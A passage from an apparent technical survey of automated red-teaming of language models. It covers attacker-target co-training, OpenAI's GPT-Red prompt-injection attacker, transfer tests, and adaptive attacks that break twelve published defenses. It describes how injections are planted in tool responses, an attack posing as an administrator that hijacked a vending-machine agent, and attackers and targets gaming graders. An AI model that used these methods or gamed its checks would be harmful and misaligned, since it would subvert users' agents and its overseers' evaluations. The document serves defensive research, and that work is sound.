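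For Qwen2.5-7B, the team removed parts of the method one at a time. The last row instead shows a variant that uses GRPO with numerical scores.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each output separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
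| GRPO variant | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

Training the attacker roughly halved the success rate on WildJailbreak, but the comparisons and the averaging mattered more on all three sets. A developer with little compute could start with a fixed attacker and a judge that compares replies, and add attacker training later.

PAIR's success rate against the hardened Qwen model also fell, from 45.0% to 7.2%. GCG's rate fell from 61.6% to 25.3%, about the same as with Self-RedTeam. GCG produces unreadable text, but AdvGame's KL penalty keeps the attacks it trains on readable, so the target never trained on attacks like GCG's.

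Compliance fell further on Llama-3.1-8B, from 98.8% to 69.9% of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests in WildJailbreak, although Paulus and colleagues describe it as only slightly lower. On XSTest, another set of such requests, compliance rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. The second reward therefore doesn't rule out excessive refusal, and a single test set may not reveal it.

### AdvGRPO's separate rewards

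Bullwinkel and colleagues made GRPO work for co-training, which Paulus and colleagues had found unstable. AdvGRPO also uses two models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. It scores each property on a scale from 0 to 1:

- A measures how far the target's reply achieves the harmful goal.
- P measures whether the attack keeps to the goal and the assigned strategy, and whether it is coherent.
- T applies only to attackers that reason before writing. It falls to zero if the attacker talks itself out of the task.
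- H measures how helpful the target's reply to a harmless request is.

The attacker's reward combines A, P and, where it applies, T. The target's reward is 1 − A on harmful goals and H on harmless requests. After the separate normalization described earlier, the algorithm takes a weighted sum of the scores and normalizes it again over the whole batch.

Simple rules close two loopholes. An attacker that answers the harmful request itself gets zero for P. A target that switches to another script when the request is in English also gets zero, because the switch can confuse the judge.

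If both models start untrained, the target soon wins almost every time, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than inventing a strong one. The attacker then has nothing to learn from. AdvGRPO therefore trains the attacker alone first, then alternates between training the two models, switching every ten steps.

In three runs per setting, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 21.8% of the time against targets trained with the full method, compared with 30.4% without separate normalization and 32.1% without the attacker's head start. But with either part removed, results varied by about 15 points or more between runs, so the size of each part's benefit is uncertain. None of the runs became unstable, so the ablation doesn't explain why Paulus and colleagues had trouble with GRPO.

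### Comparing the three systems

All three papers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but measured different starting values for it, so the table gives each paper's own figures before and after training. The last column is the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that the target answered.

| System | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 27.8% → 16.1% | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
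| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 18.8% → 8.1% | 85.9% → 31.7% | 99.2% → 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 18.8% → 4.7% | 85.9% → 21.2% | 99.2% → 88.8% |
| AdvGame | 31.6% → 4.7% | 69.6% → 8.5% | 100% → 94.4% |

AdvGame shows the largest reduction in successful attacks. For AdvGRPO, the larger attacker produced a more resistant target but also more unnecessary refusals.

Nearly all of the advantage that Bullwinkel and colleagues claim over AdvGame on XSTest comes from differences in measurement. They report that their target, trained with the 7B attacker, answered 95.6% of harmless requests, compared with 81.2% for AdvGame, but they took the second figure from the AdvGame paper. The untrained model scored 95.6% in their own test and 82.4% in AdvGame's.

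### Whether co-training keeps attacks varied

Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more varied, as measured by embedding similarity, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed target. When GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics, one tactic accounted for 86.3% of the fixed-target attacker's attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% of Self-RedTeam's. The effective number of tactics, which gives less weight to rare ones, was 4.6 for Self-RedTeam and 1.9 for the fixed-target attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues, however, found that their attacker came to rely on a few ways of framing a request during co-training.

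These results don't necessarily conflict, because Self-RedTeam's figures compare co-training with training against a fixed target, while AdvGRPO's show how one kind of attacker changed over time. An attacker can narrow during co-training and still narrow less than it would against a fixed target, as Tava's single comparison suggested for the middle of training.

But *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* also reports that the variety of attacks stayed high throughout training, while AdvGRPO's did not. Updating the target is therefore not enough to keep attacks varied, and the systems differ in several other ways that could explain the gap. Self-RedTeam drew on 26,000 harmful and harmless requests, whereas AdvGRPO's attacker trained on part of the 520 requests in AdvBench. Private reasoning also seems to matter, since self-play without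 it produced the least varied attacks, even compared with those of the attacker with a fixed target.

Part of Self-RedTeam's advantage may also come from subject matter. The attacker with a fixed target kept writing about disinformation campaigns whatever the original request was, and only about 60% of its attacks preserved the original intent. Repeating one subject lowers the variety measured by embeddings, even if the tactics are the same as Self-RedTeam's. The number of distinct tactics is better evidence, though it depends on GPT-4o's labels.

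### GPT-Red's threat model and practice queries

OpenAI applied co-training on a much larger scale with GPT-Red, which mainly attacks agents through prompt injection. Training it took about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI gives no absolute figure but calls this the largest published safety run of its kind.

GPT-Red's goals include stealing simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting files. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text of the tool response or file that it may change. It cannot change files that the agent treats as trusted, such as the user's standing instructions.

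GPT-Red can test an attack before submitting it. It writes a draft to a file and calls a tool that places the draft in the target's task and runs the target. The tool returns what the target did and the verdicts of language-model judges. GPT-Red can then edit the draft and try again. It can also write a program that tests many variations at once, which saves room in its context.

OpenAI built most of the training tasks from those it already used to improve its models' abilities. The tasks cover web browsing, email and calendar services, programming and other tool use. In some, GPT-Red plants its instructions in an image. In direct injections, it writes a chat message that tries to override a higher-priority rule, such as an order to keep a PIN secret, and a program can check the result.

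### The training loop

Each round of training has seven steps:

1. The program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and a target model.
2. It chooses the place for the attack, usually a tool response, and gives GPT-Red a goal and the information it may see.
3. GPT-Red practices against the target and submits a final attack. The program discards the practice runs.
4. Programs and language models check the final attack. If it breaks the rules of the task, GPT-Red gets a reward of 0.
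5. The program inserts the attack, and the target continues its work from that point.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieved its goal. The target's reward depends on resisting the attack and finishing the user's original task.
7. The algorithm updates both models.

The validity check in step 4 matters because training will push the attacker toward shortcuts. In some direct-injection tasks, attackers learned to use unusual languages or formatting that triggered the checking program without clearly breaking the rule. These count as successes, but they reveal flaws in the test rather than in the target. OpenAI later improved the grading to remove such ambiguities.

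For jailbreaks, a rubric measures how close the target's reply comes to the most harmful answer possible for the goal. Training pushes GPT-Red to raise this score and the target to lower it by refusing or giving a safe answer. The two filters described earlier also apply, one against attacks that already contain the forbidden content and the other against implausible conversations.

### Training against many targets

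In early experiments with a single target, OpenAI found that attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding more targets helped, especially targets that resisted different kinds of attack.

Suppose each of three targets is vulnerable to a different kind of attack. An attacker that always uses the same kind succeeds a third of the time. One that uses its practice queries to find the current target's weakness can succeed every time. The benefit disappears if one kind of attack works on all the targets, so a developer should choose targets with different weaknesses.

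OpenAI trained an attacker against nine frozen models and then tried the attacks it found for one model on the other eight. Many didn't transfer, which suggests the attacker had adapted to each target. This experiment supports using many targets, but it isn't evidence for co-training because the targets were frozen.

Other experiments also updated the target. The attacker's success rate dipped whenever the target learned to resist its current strategy and recovered when the attacker found a new one. Later versions of the attacker were generally better against every version of the target, so the attacker hadn't forgotten how to beat old ones. OpenAI also reports, without giving figures, that attackers trained against a fixed target did worse against other models and were more likely to narrow their range of attacks.

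Targets became more resistant when they trained against a learning attacker than against a frozen, prompted one, even if the frozen attacker could practice. However, most of the direct injection benchmarks consist of attacks by OpenAI's own trained attackers, so they probably favor targets that trained against such an attacker.

It's unclear how much of GPT-Red's final run was co-training. OpenAI describes the targets as training at the same time as GPT-Red, but in its account of the final run it refers to a set of past models, up to GPT-5.5, without saying how many of them were still learning.

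### How GPT-Red compares with people and GPT-5.5

OpenAI recreated the scenarios of a public prompt-injection competition from late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. In its July 2026 post, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people. Prompted GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had no practice queries to the target, and much better when it did, though still not as well as GPT-Red. Access to the target therefore explains part of GPT-Red's lead over people.

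The human comparison may also be uneven because the competition asked people both to cause a harmful action and to keep it out of the agent's final reply, but OpenAI doesn't mention the second requirement in its description of GPT-Red's test. OpenAI also notes that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

GPT-Red also attacked an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Andon Labs built the agent, which controlled prices, stock and orders. GPT-Red first practiced on a close simulation, then sent its attack to the real agent, posing as a trusted administrator. It achieved all three of its goals, getting the agent to lower the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This shows that an attack can carry over from a simulation to a deployed product, but it is a single case,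 and an outsider would rarely have such a close copy to practice on.

OpenAI also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training run against GPT versions that had not been targets in that run. The attacks worked much more often on earlier GPT-5 models than on later ones, in some cases nearly twice as often. GPT-Red could not adapt its attacks during the replay, so the results probably understate what it could do against these models with practice.

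### What GPT-5.6 gained

GPT-Red finished training before it generated the attacks used to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 was therefore not part of the co-training, and its results mainly show how useful a strong attacker's output is as training data.

| Test | Attacks from | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that imitates the target's own reasoning | A trained attacker | 5.2% resisted | 95.9% resisted |
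| Known injections in connected services | Not specified | 64.9% resisted | 100% resisted |
| Known injections in search and tool calls | Not specified | 42.3% resisted | 91.0% resisted |
| Attacks from the competition | People | – | 100% resisted |
| New attacks on the competition's scenarios | GPT-Red | – | Under 4% of attempts succeed |

The rows for known injections come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and refer to Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. In the row for human attacks, the grader recorded one success, which OpenAI reclassified as an error after a person checked it.

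The improvement is large, but GPT-Red may not account for all of it. Several model versions came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, and OpenAI also changed other parts of their training. OpenAI began training on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red with GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or with GPT-5.3, according to the post. It doesn't report results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without these attacks, so it's unclear how much they contributed.

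Some of the tests are also close to the training data. For one of them, OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept some task collections and all programming tasks out of training. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks. This is good evidence that resistance extends to harder attacks and new tasks, but not that it extends to attackers whose approach differs from GPT-Red's. Five of the six benchmark sets for direct injection came from OpenAI's automated attackers, and the sixth, Tensor Trust, came from an online game played by people.

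A low success rate per query doesn't mean that few tasks are vulnerable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but OpenAI calculates this kind of rate by dividing successes by queries to the target, so failed drafts lower it. At 0.05% per query, an attacker with 1,000 independent queries would still have a 39% chance of at least one success.

Agents remain harder to defend. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's success rates were higher when attacks came through tools and outside content than through chat. Yin and colleagues' small model, an attacker from outside OpenAI, also had more success against GPT-5.6 Terra, though on different tasks.

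OpenAI reports that the model's general abilities were unaffected and that it didn't refuse legitimate requests more often. Like the other results, these are OpenAI's claims about its own product. Nobody outside the company can repeat the tests with the same attacker, because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal.

### Jailbreaks and later models

GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and attacks through images than on other prompt injections. Consistent with this, OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on a test of difficult multi-turn jailbreaks, but clearly better on prompt injection. The jailbreak test leaves out the filters that protect the released product, and OpenAI treats the results as provisional.

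OpenAI reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions. It tested Astra with its latest internal red-teaming attackers, but credits the improvement to new safety training techniques in general. A separate OpenAI safety overview adds that Astra handled difficult requests from human red-teamers and real use more safely, with fewer unnecessary refusals. Neither account separates the effect of trained attackers from that of the other changes.

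## Testing the attacker on new goals and models

An attacker may succeed against its training target because it is generally good at attacking language models, or because it has learned that target's quirks. Developers can tell which only by testing the attacker on new targets and goals. Researchers test new targets in three ways and often call all three "transfer".

### Three tests called transfer

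| Test | What stays fixed | What a high success rate shows |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying saved attacks | The text of each attack | The new target shares weaknesses with the old one |
| Running the unchanged attacker | The attacker's weights | The attacker's existing skill works on the new target |
| Training further on the new target | Nothing except the starting weights | The attacker is a good starting point for breaking the new target |

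Replay needs only one query per saved attack and is a good way to check whether an old weakness has returned in a new version of a model. OpenAI used it to compare GPT versions on attacks from GPT-Red's training run. Saved attacks have an advantage over new ones because they have already worked on some target. But they can't adapt, so a low success rate on replay is weak evidence that the new target is robust. The result also depends on the source of the attacks. *SoK* (2026), which replayed prompts built on four models against three others, concludes that prompts built on an advanced model are a particular risk to weaker models.

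An attacker with no further training can write new attacks for the new target and use the target's replies if the setup provides them. In this kind of test, Slingshot's success rate fell from 67% to almost zero on some models. Training the attacker further against the new target takes many more queries, but it comes closest to showing what a determined adversary with access to the target could achieve.

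Yin and colleagues ran the unchanged attacker and then trained it further, starting from the attacker they had trained up to GPT-5.6-Terra. Their benchmark, AgentDyn, has 560 cases in which an agent comes across planted instructions while shopping, working on GitHub or handling everyday tasks. The attacker wrote ten injections for each case. The table shows the unchanged attacker's results on five new targets. (A sixth had a built-in defense.)

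| Target | Untrained attacker, ASR@10 | Trained attacker, ASR@1 | Trained attacker, ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0% | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0% | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 0.2% | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 0% | 6.6% | 21.8% |

The attacker clearly learned something general, since the same 4-billion-parameter model almost never succeeded before training. But its success varies so much between targets that a test on one new model is little help in predicting how it will do against the next. The rates also include the GitHub cases, about a third of the total, which the attacker had trained on. Against GPT-6-Luna, it succeeded in 80% of the GitHub cases, 47% of the everyday ones and 15% of the shopping ones. Without the GitHub cases, ASR@10 falls from 47% to about 32%.

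New tasks changed the attacker's success rate even when the target stayed the same. Against GPT-5.6-Terra, the attacker's ASR@10 was 45.0% on AgentDyn and 29.9% on AgentDojo.

Training the attacker further against Muse-Spark-1.2, a Meta model, raised ASR@10 from 35.5% to 82.3%. It also raised ASR@10 on the next version, Muse-Spark-1.3, from 22.0% to 73.9%, without any training on that model. The original 35.5% therefore reflected how well the attacker's existing skill suited Muse-Spark-1.2, and greatly understated how vulnerable the model was.

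The results of further training still depend on the starting point. An attacker that went straight from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5.6-Terra reached 1.6%, compared with 45.0% for the one that trained on GPT-5.6-Luna in between.

### Which training targets help most

Attackers trained against resistant models often do better on new models. *PsychJail* (2026), which trains attackers to persuade a target over several turns, reports that an attacker trained on the easily broken Mistral-7B succeeded 94.6% of the time on that model but only 57.2% on the others. Attackers trained on the more resistant Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B succeeded about 84% of the time on models they hadn't trained on. Similarly, He et al. found that the success rate of an attacker trained on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90.9% on that model to 42.1% on new targets, while the rate for one trained on gpt-oss-20b fell from 80.1% to 72.0%.

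These averages cover different models, though, because each one leaves out the attacker's own training target. An attacker trained on an easy target is therefore tested on a harder set of models than one trained on a hard target. If the Mistral and Gemma attackers in *PsychJail* were equally good, success on Mistral would have to be 82 percentage points higher than on Gemma to produce the gap, so the choice of test models probably explains only part of it. In He and colleagues' comparison, a difference of about 60 points between Qwen and gpt-oss-20b would be enough to explain the whole gap, and a difference that large is quite possible. A fairer test would evaluate every attacker on the same few models and keep those models out of training.

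The choice of new targets can also hide an attacker's weakness. One of Park and colleagues' attackers succeeded 97.3% of the time on its training target and 98.1% on three others. Attackers from the same project almost always failed against gpt-oss-20b, though that test used a stricter measure of success.

Testing an attacker on a target that trained against it is a poor way to evaluate either model. *MAGIC* (2026), another co-training method, found that its attacker beat an untrained one on every ordinary target but lost most of this advantage on the target that had trained alongside it. That target had learned to resist this attacker's style, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would resist other attackers.

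### NVIDIA's general-purpose attacker

Padmakumar and colleagues tested whether an attacker can learn to pursue goals it wasn't trained on. The training goals mostly involved abusive or sexual language, with a few others such as producing Windows product keys. The new goals were technical and included writing malware, exploiting a web template system, and importing software packages that don't exist. Someone could exploit the last of these by publishing malicious code under the missing package's name.

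The system prepares and trains the attacker as follows:

1. A large model, Qwen3-235B, expands each goal into specific examples and ways of disguising the request. It also writes the five yes-or-no questions for the judge.
2. The program combines a goal, an example and a disguise into an instruction. This gave 36,220 training instructions.
3. The attacker, Qwen3-8B, writes five attacks for each instruction. A judge answers the questions about the target's replies, and GRPO updates the attacker.
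4. For the new goals, the large model writes examples and disguises in the same way, but garak's detectors decide which attacks succeed. The attacker never trains on their verdicts.

The main system's rewards were −0.2 for malformed output, 0 for a failed attack and 1 for a success, although an appendix gives 0.2 for a success. In the single-goal experiments, raising the two lower rewards to 0 and 0.2 made little difference, probably because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. The change reduced the gap between a success and a valid failure from 1 to 0.8 and left the gap between a valid failure and malformed output at 0.2.

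The team also compared Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12b-it and Mixtral-8x22B as training targets. The best validation score came from training against Gemma for three passes through the data, with Gemma also acting as the judge. The table shows average success rates against Qwen3-8B and Gemma.

| Attacker | Training goals | New goals |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 33.9% | 20.9% |
| Trained against Gemma-3-12b-it | 85% | 29.4% |
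| Trained against Qwen3-8B | – | 37.8% |

Training helped on new goals, but much less than on the training goals. The untrained attacker was a strong baseline because its instructions already contained a disguise. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because a language model judged results on the training goals using the same questions that were used to compute the reward, while detectors judged results on the new goals. Some of the improvement on the training goals may come from the attacker learning what satisfies those questions.

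The validation score, which used only training goals, was a poor guide to performance on new goals. It favored the Gemma-trained attacker, although the Qwen-trained one did better on new goals. It also favored three passes through the data, although success on some new goals peaked earlier. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) similarly fine-tuned an attacker on nine safety policies and found that success on four other policies fell once the training data exceeded 3,000 examples per policy. Developers who want a general attacker should therefore hold out one group of goals for deciding when to stop training and another for the final test.

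The results for new goals are also uncertain because the malware detector only checks for code, so a reply that refuses the exact request but provides related code can count as a success. Both target models in the test were also targets in training, so this mainly tests new goals, not new models. Every result comes from a single training run. Adding a diversity reward improved success on new goals in one setting but made training collapse in the best one.

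One pass took about 15 hours on 16 H100 GPUs, so three passes come to roughly 720 GPU-hours. The finished attacker can attempt a new goal without more training.

### Red-TTT: training on one goal at a time

More queries help a frozen attacker only if it has a reasonable chance of writing something that works. Suppose that chance is 0.01% per attempt for a particular goal. The attacker then has a 1.2% chance of success within 120 attempts, and 2,048 attempts raise this only to 18.5%. *Red-TTT* therefore updates the attacker's weights during the attack, to make a working attack more likely on the next attempt. For each goal, it works as follows:

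1. The program attaches a new LoRA adapter to the attacker, which writes eight attacks.
2. The target answers, and the program scores each reply.
3. One update makes the best attacks more probable. It also uses up to two of the best attacks from earlier rounds.
4. After 15 rounds, or 120 attacks, the program discards the adapter and starts again on the next goal.

The reward is

r = 2c + ρd + 0.3e

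where c is the HarmBench classifier's probability that the reply meets the goal, and d grades how convincing and specific the reply is. The factor ρ reduces that grade if the attack has few words in common with the goal, and e gives a little credit for longer replies that aren't refusals. A group of failed attacks can therefore still produce a useful update.

The goal needs only one working attack, so *Red-TTT* concentrates on the best attack instead of raising the average. The advantage of attack i among n attacks is

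A_i = exp(βr_i) / Σ exp(βr_j) − 1/n

where β rises from 0.33 in the first round to 5 in the last. The table shows the advantages for a group of eight attacks with rewards of 1, 0.6 and six zeros, leaving out attacks from earlier rounds.

| Reward | GRPO | *Red-TTT*, first round | *Red-TTT*, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.22 | +0.037 | +0.73 |
| 0.6 | +1.11 | +0.017 | −0.01 |
| 0 | −0.55 | −0.009 | −0.12 |

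Early rounds reinforce both promising attacks, as GRPO does, while the last round reinforces only the best.

The experiments used 200 HarmBench goals, four targets and three starting attackers, all based on Qwen2.5-7B. The frozen attackers reached an average of 55.9% of goals within 120 attempts, and *Red-TTT* reached 72.4%. *Red-TTT* did better in all 12 combinations of target and attacker, including those with an attacker already trained by reinforcement learning. It reached between 23% and 69% of the goals that the frozen attacker had failed to reach, depending on the combination. In the one combination where the team gave the frozen attacker more attempts, the frozen attacker needed about 17 times as many to match *Red-TTT*.

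Some goals were hard because the attacker itself refused to write attacks. In one published example, its highest-scoring outputs were refusals for several rounds, and it first succeeded only after the updates had overcome these refusals. A frozen attacker without safety training might also have reached some of these goals.

The HarmBench classifier supplied part of the reward and helped determine which attacks succeeded, so the team had Gemini 3 Flash rescore the replies from one of the starting attackers. Each cell gives the rate for the frozen attacker, then for *Red-TTT*.

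| Target | HarmBench classifier | Gemini, same rubric | Gemini, stricter rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 49.0% → 66.0% | 37.5% → 45.5% | 25.5% → 31.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.5% → 47.5% | 3.5% → 7.5% | 2.5% → 6.0% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 49.0% → 71.5% | 36.5% → 49.5% | 26.5% → 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.0% → 44.0% | 23.5% → 35.5% | 17.5% → 27.5% |

Under the independent judge, the average gain fell from 19 percentage points to 9 with the same rubric and 7.5 with a stricter one, although *Red-TTT* concludes that the effect doesn't shrink. The relative gain was more stable, with 50%, 37% and 42% more successes than the frozen attacker, respectively. On gpt-oss-20b, the independent judge rejected most of the reported successes for both attackers.

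*Red-TTT* also replayed attacks it had developed against Llama-3-8B on gpt-oss-20b. They worked for 7.5% of goals, while training directly against gpt-oss-20b reached 47.5% by a slightly stricter criterion. Replay used one attack per goal and direct training used 120, which explains part of the gap. With a single new attempt per goal, the untrained attacker succeeded 1.0% of the time.

The method is sensitive to its settings. With Llama-3-8B as the target, replacing the method's advantage formula with GRPO's lowered success from 66% to 50%, and leaving out attacks from earlier rounds lowered it to 46%, compared with 49% for the frozen attacker. The paper doesn't report repeated runs, but the overall improvement is unlikely to be luck because the gains were consistent across 12 combinations.

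For 200 goals, the method takes 24,000 attacks and 3,000 small updates per target. The stated budget leaves out the calls in which the target grades its own replies for d, which roughly double the number of calls to the target. An outsider would have to pay for these calls, and the provider might notice them. The program discards each adapter, so nothing learned on one goal helps with the next. Training a separate adapter for each goal therefore makes most sense for a short list of important goals that a general attacker has failed to reach.

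### How to report a comparison

A comparison between attackers should include the following:

1. **Equal query budgets.** Give every attacker the same number of calls to the target, including practice and grading calls, and report training calls separately. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison of 89% with 31% in which one method got the best of 392 replies per goal and the other got a single reply.
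2. **An untrained baseline.** Run the starting model with good attack instructions and the same budget. Also send the plain request repeatedly. When Chouldechova and colleagues did this 50 times per request against Llama 2 7B, they succeeded on 83% of requests, close to the 88% that another study had reported for its best jailbreak with a similar judge. A high rate for plain requests can also mean that the requests are harmless. In that study's set, only one of ten political requests clearly broke OpenAI's policy.
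3. **Several training seeds.** Ten thousand attacks from one trained attacker can pin down its success rate to within about a percentage point, but they don't show what another training run would produce. If three runs reach 60%, 70% and 80%, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 70% ± 25 points.
4. **A judge that wasn't used in training.** Check its errors separately for each target. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two targets both really fail 50% of the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of errors on the two targets.

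Reports should also give the number of goals. With 200 goals, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points from the choice of goals alone.

### Interpreting ASR@k and zero successes

ASR@1 doesn't determine ASR@k, because k attempts help only on goals that the attacker can reach. Suppose ASR@1 is 10%:

| Chance of success per attempt | ASR@1 | ASR@8 | ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
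| 10% on every goal | 10% | 57% | almost 100% |
| 20% on half the goals, 0% on the rest | 10% | 42% | 50% |

The ASR@8 values are 1 − 0.9⁸ and ½(1 − 0.8⁸). For a given ASR@1, ASR@k is highest when all goals are equally hard. Yin and colleagues' attacker had an ASR@1 of 21.4% against GPT-6-Luna. If all cases were equally hard, its ASR@10 would be 91%. The measured ASR@10 was 47.3%, so the attacker's successes were concentrated on some of the cases.

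ASR@k can also change while ASR@1 stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of Llama 2 and found that the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest settings. But the success rate within 49 replies rose, because requests that had almost never worked now worked occasionally. Reports should therefore give both ASR@1 and ASR@k, along with the share of goals the attacker never reached.

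An attacker that fails in all 300 of its independent attempts probably has a true success rate below 1%, because at 1% the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. But attempts on the same goal are not independent. If the 300 attempts are ten on each of 30 goals, the attacker might still succeed on up to about 10% of similar goals (3 divided by 30).

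Yin and colleagues' untrained attacker failed in all 5,600 of its attempts against GPT-6-Luna, ten for each of 560 cases. Even counting each case only once, this puts the share of cases in which it could succeed within ten attempts below about 0.5%. This limit applies only to the attacker before training. After training on other models, it succeeded in 47.3% of the cases.

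## Testing defended systems

Developers often test a new defense on a fixed set of known attacks, which shows only how well it resists those attacks. Real attackers can see how the finished product responds and adapt, so a fair test needs an attacker that learns from the defense's responses.

*Render Before Reading* (2026) shows that a defense can look stronger than it is when attacks are not optimized against it. Its defense presents untrusted text to an agent as an image. On some of AgentDojo's banking and workspace tasks, plain-text attacks optimized with reinforcement learning succeeded 27.8% of the time against GPT-5.4 mini without the defense. The same attacks succeeded only 1.1% of the time when shown as images, but attacks optimized for images succeeded 12.2% of the time. The defense therefore cut the success rate by a little more than half, much less than the replayed attacks suggested.

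### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations attacked 12 published defenses. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. For each defense, the team chose the attack it thought most likely to work.

| Kind of defense | Defense | Attack | Adaptive result |
|---|---|---|---|
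| Extra prompts | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Search, people | 95% or more |
| Extra prompts | RPO | RL, gradients | 98% with RL |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | RL | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | RL | Every case tested |
| Training on attacks | Meta-SecAlign | Search, people | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Search, people | 90% or more |
| Filters | PIGuard | Search, people | 71% |
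| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | RL | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| Hidden checks | MELON | Search, people | 76–95% |

Reinforcement learning accounts for only four of the 12 results. In each session, an attacker model without safety training sent an attack, received the reply and a score, and revised the attack, for five rounds. The best of the five scores became the reward, and GRPO updated the attacker using 32 sessions per sample. The score used the target's token probabilities, so the attacker got a graded reward even when every attack failed. The attacker also received the methods section of the defense's paper. Few outsiders would have this much information.

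For the other eight defenses, the team used a search and a public competition with over 500 participants. In the search, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attacks, with up to 800 queries per case. On 29 scenarios that both the search and the participants attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in each. This comparison favors people because many of them tried each scenario, while the search had one run.

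The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks depends on the model behind the defense. In the table, the fixed attack is a standard AgentDojo template, and the last column gives the share of ordinary user tasks the agent completed.

| Model and defense | Fixed attack | Search | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
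| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| GPT-5 Mini, none | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 76% |
| GPT-5 Mini, PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 54% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, no added defense | 5% | 96% | 73% |

The fixed attack failed on GPT-5 Mini with or without a defense, so it couldn't show whether any defense helped. The search results suggest that Spotlighting helped, although the paper says that prompt-based defenses add no robustness. Results varied a good deal between search runs, so chance may explain part of the apparent benefit.

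The team left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent commits to a plan before it reads untrusted data. An injection can't change that plan, so the attacks would have failed in most of the scenarios. The results therefore don't show that every kind of defense fails. But these designs suit only tasks whose steps don't depend on what the agent reads.

### Three trained attackers

RL-Hammer, AutoInject and PISmith all use GRPO to train models that write prompt injections, and none needs the target's weights or token probabilities. They differ mainly in how they learn when the target resists almost every injection.

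| | RL-Hammer | AutoInject | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-4B |
| Source of reward | A program checks the agent's tool call | A program checks the agent's actions, and a model compares attacks | A judge decides whether the target did the planted task |
| Remedy for rare success | An easier second target | Comparison with the best attack so far | An entropy bonus and extra weight on successes |
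| Training | One attacker on 310 cases | A new attacker for each case | One attacker on 100 examples |

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduced RL-Hammer, which trains an attacker on an easy target and a defended one together from the start. Training on the easy target first and then moving to the defended one failed because the attacker had become too specialized. An attack earns 1 if it works on both targets, α if it works only on the defended one, and 1 − α if it works only on the easy one, where α is between 0 and 1. Some attacks learned on the easy target also work on the defended one, and these earn more.

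Like Auto-RT's downgraded copy, the easy target stops helping the attacker learn once nearly every attack works on it. *Heads of Security* (2026) reports that, in a test of another defense, an RL-Hammer attacker succeeded in 98.4% of training attacks on the easy target but 3.2% on the defended one. A low success rate after such a run may partly reflect how little the attacker learned about the defense.

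AutoInject uses GPT-4o-mini to compare each new attack with the best one so far. The probability that the new attack is better becomes part of the reward, so two failed attacks can still earn different rewards. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, removing this comparison lowered AutoInject's success rate against GPT-5-nano from 36.6% to 25.0%, but made little difference against GPT-4.1-nano, which is much easier to attack. However, GPT-4o-mini may score an attack higher even if it brings the target no closer to failing.

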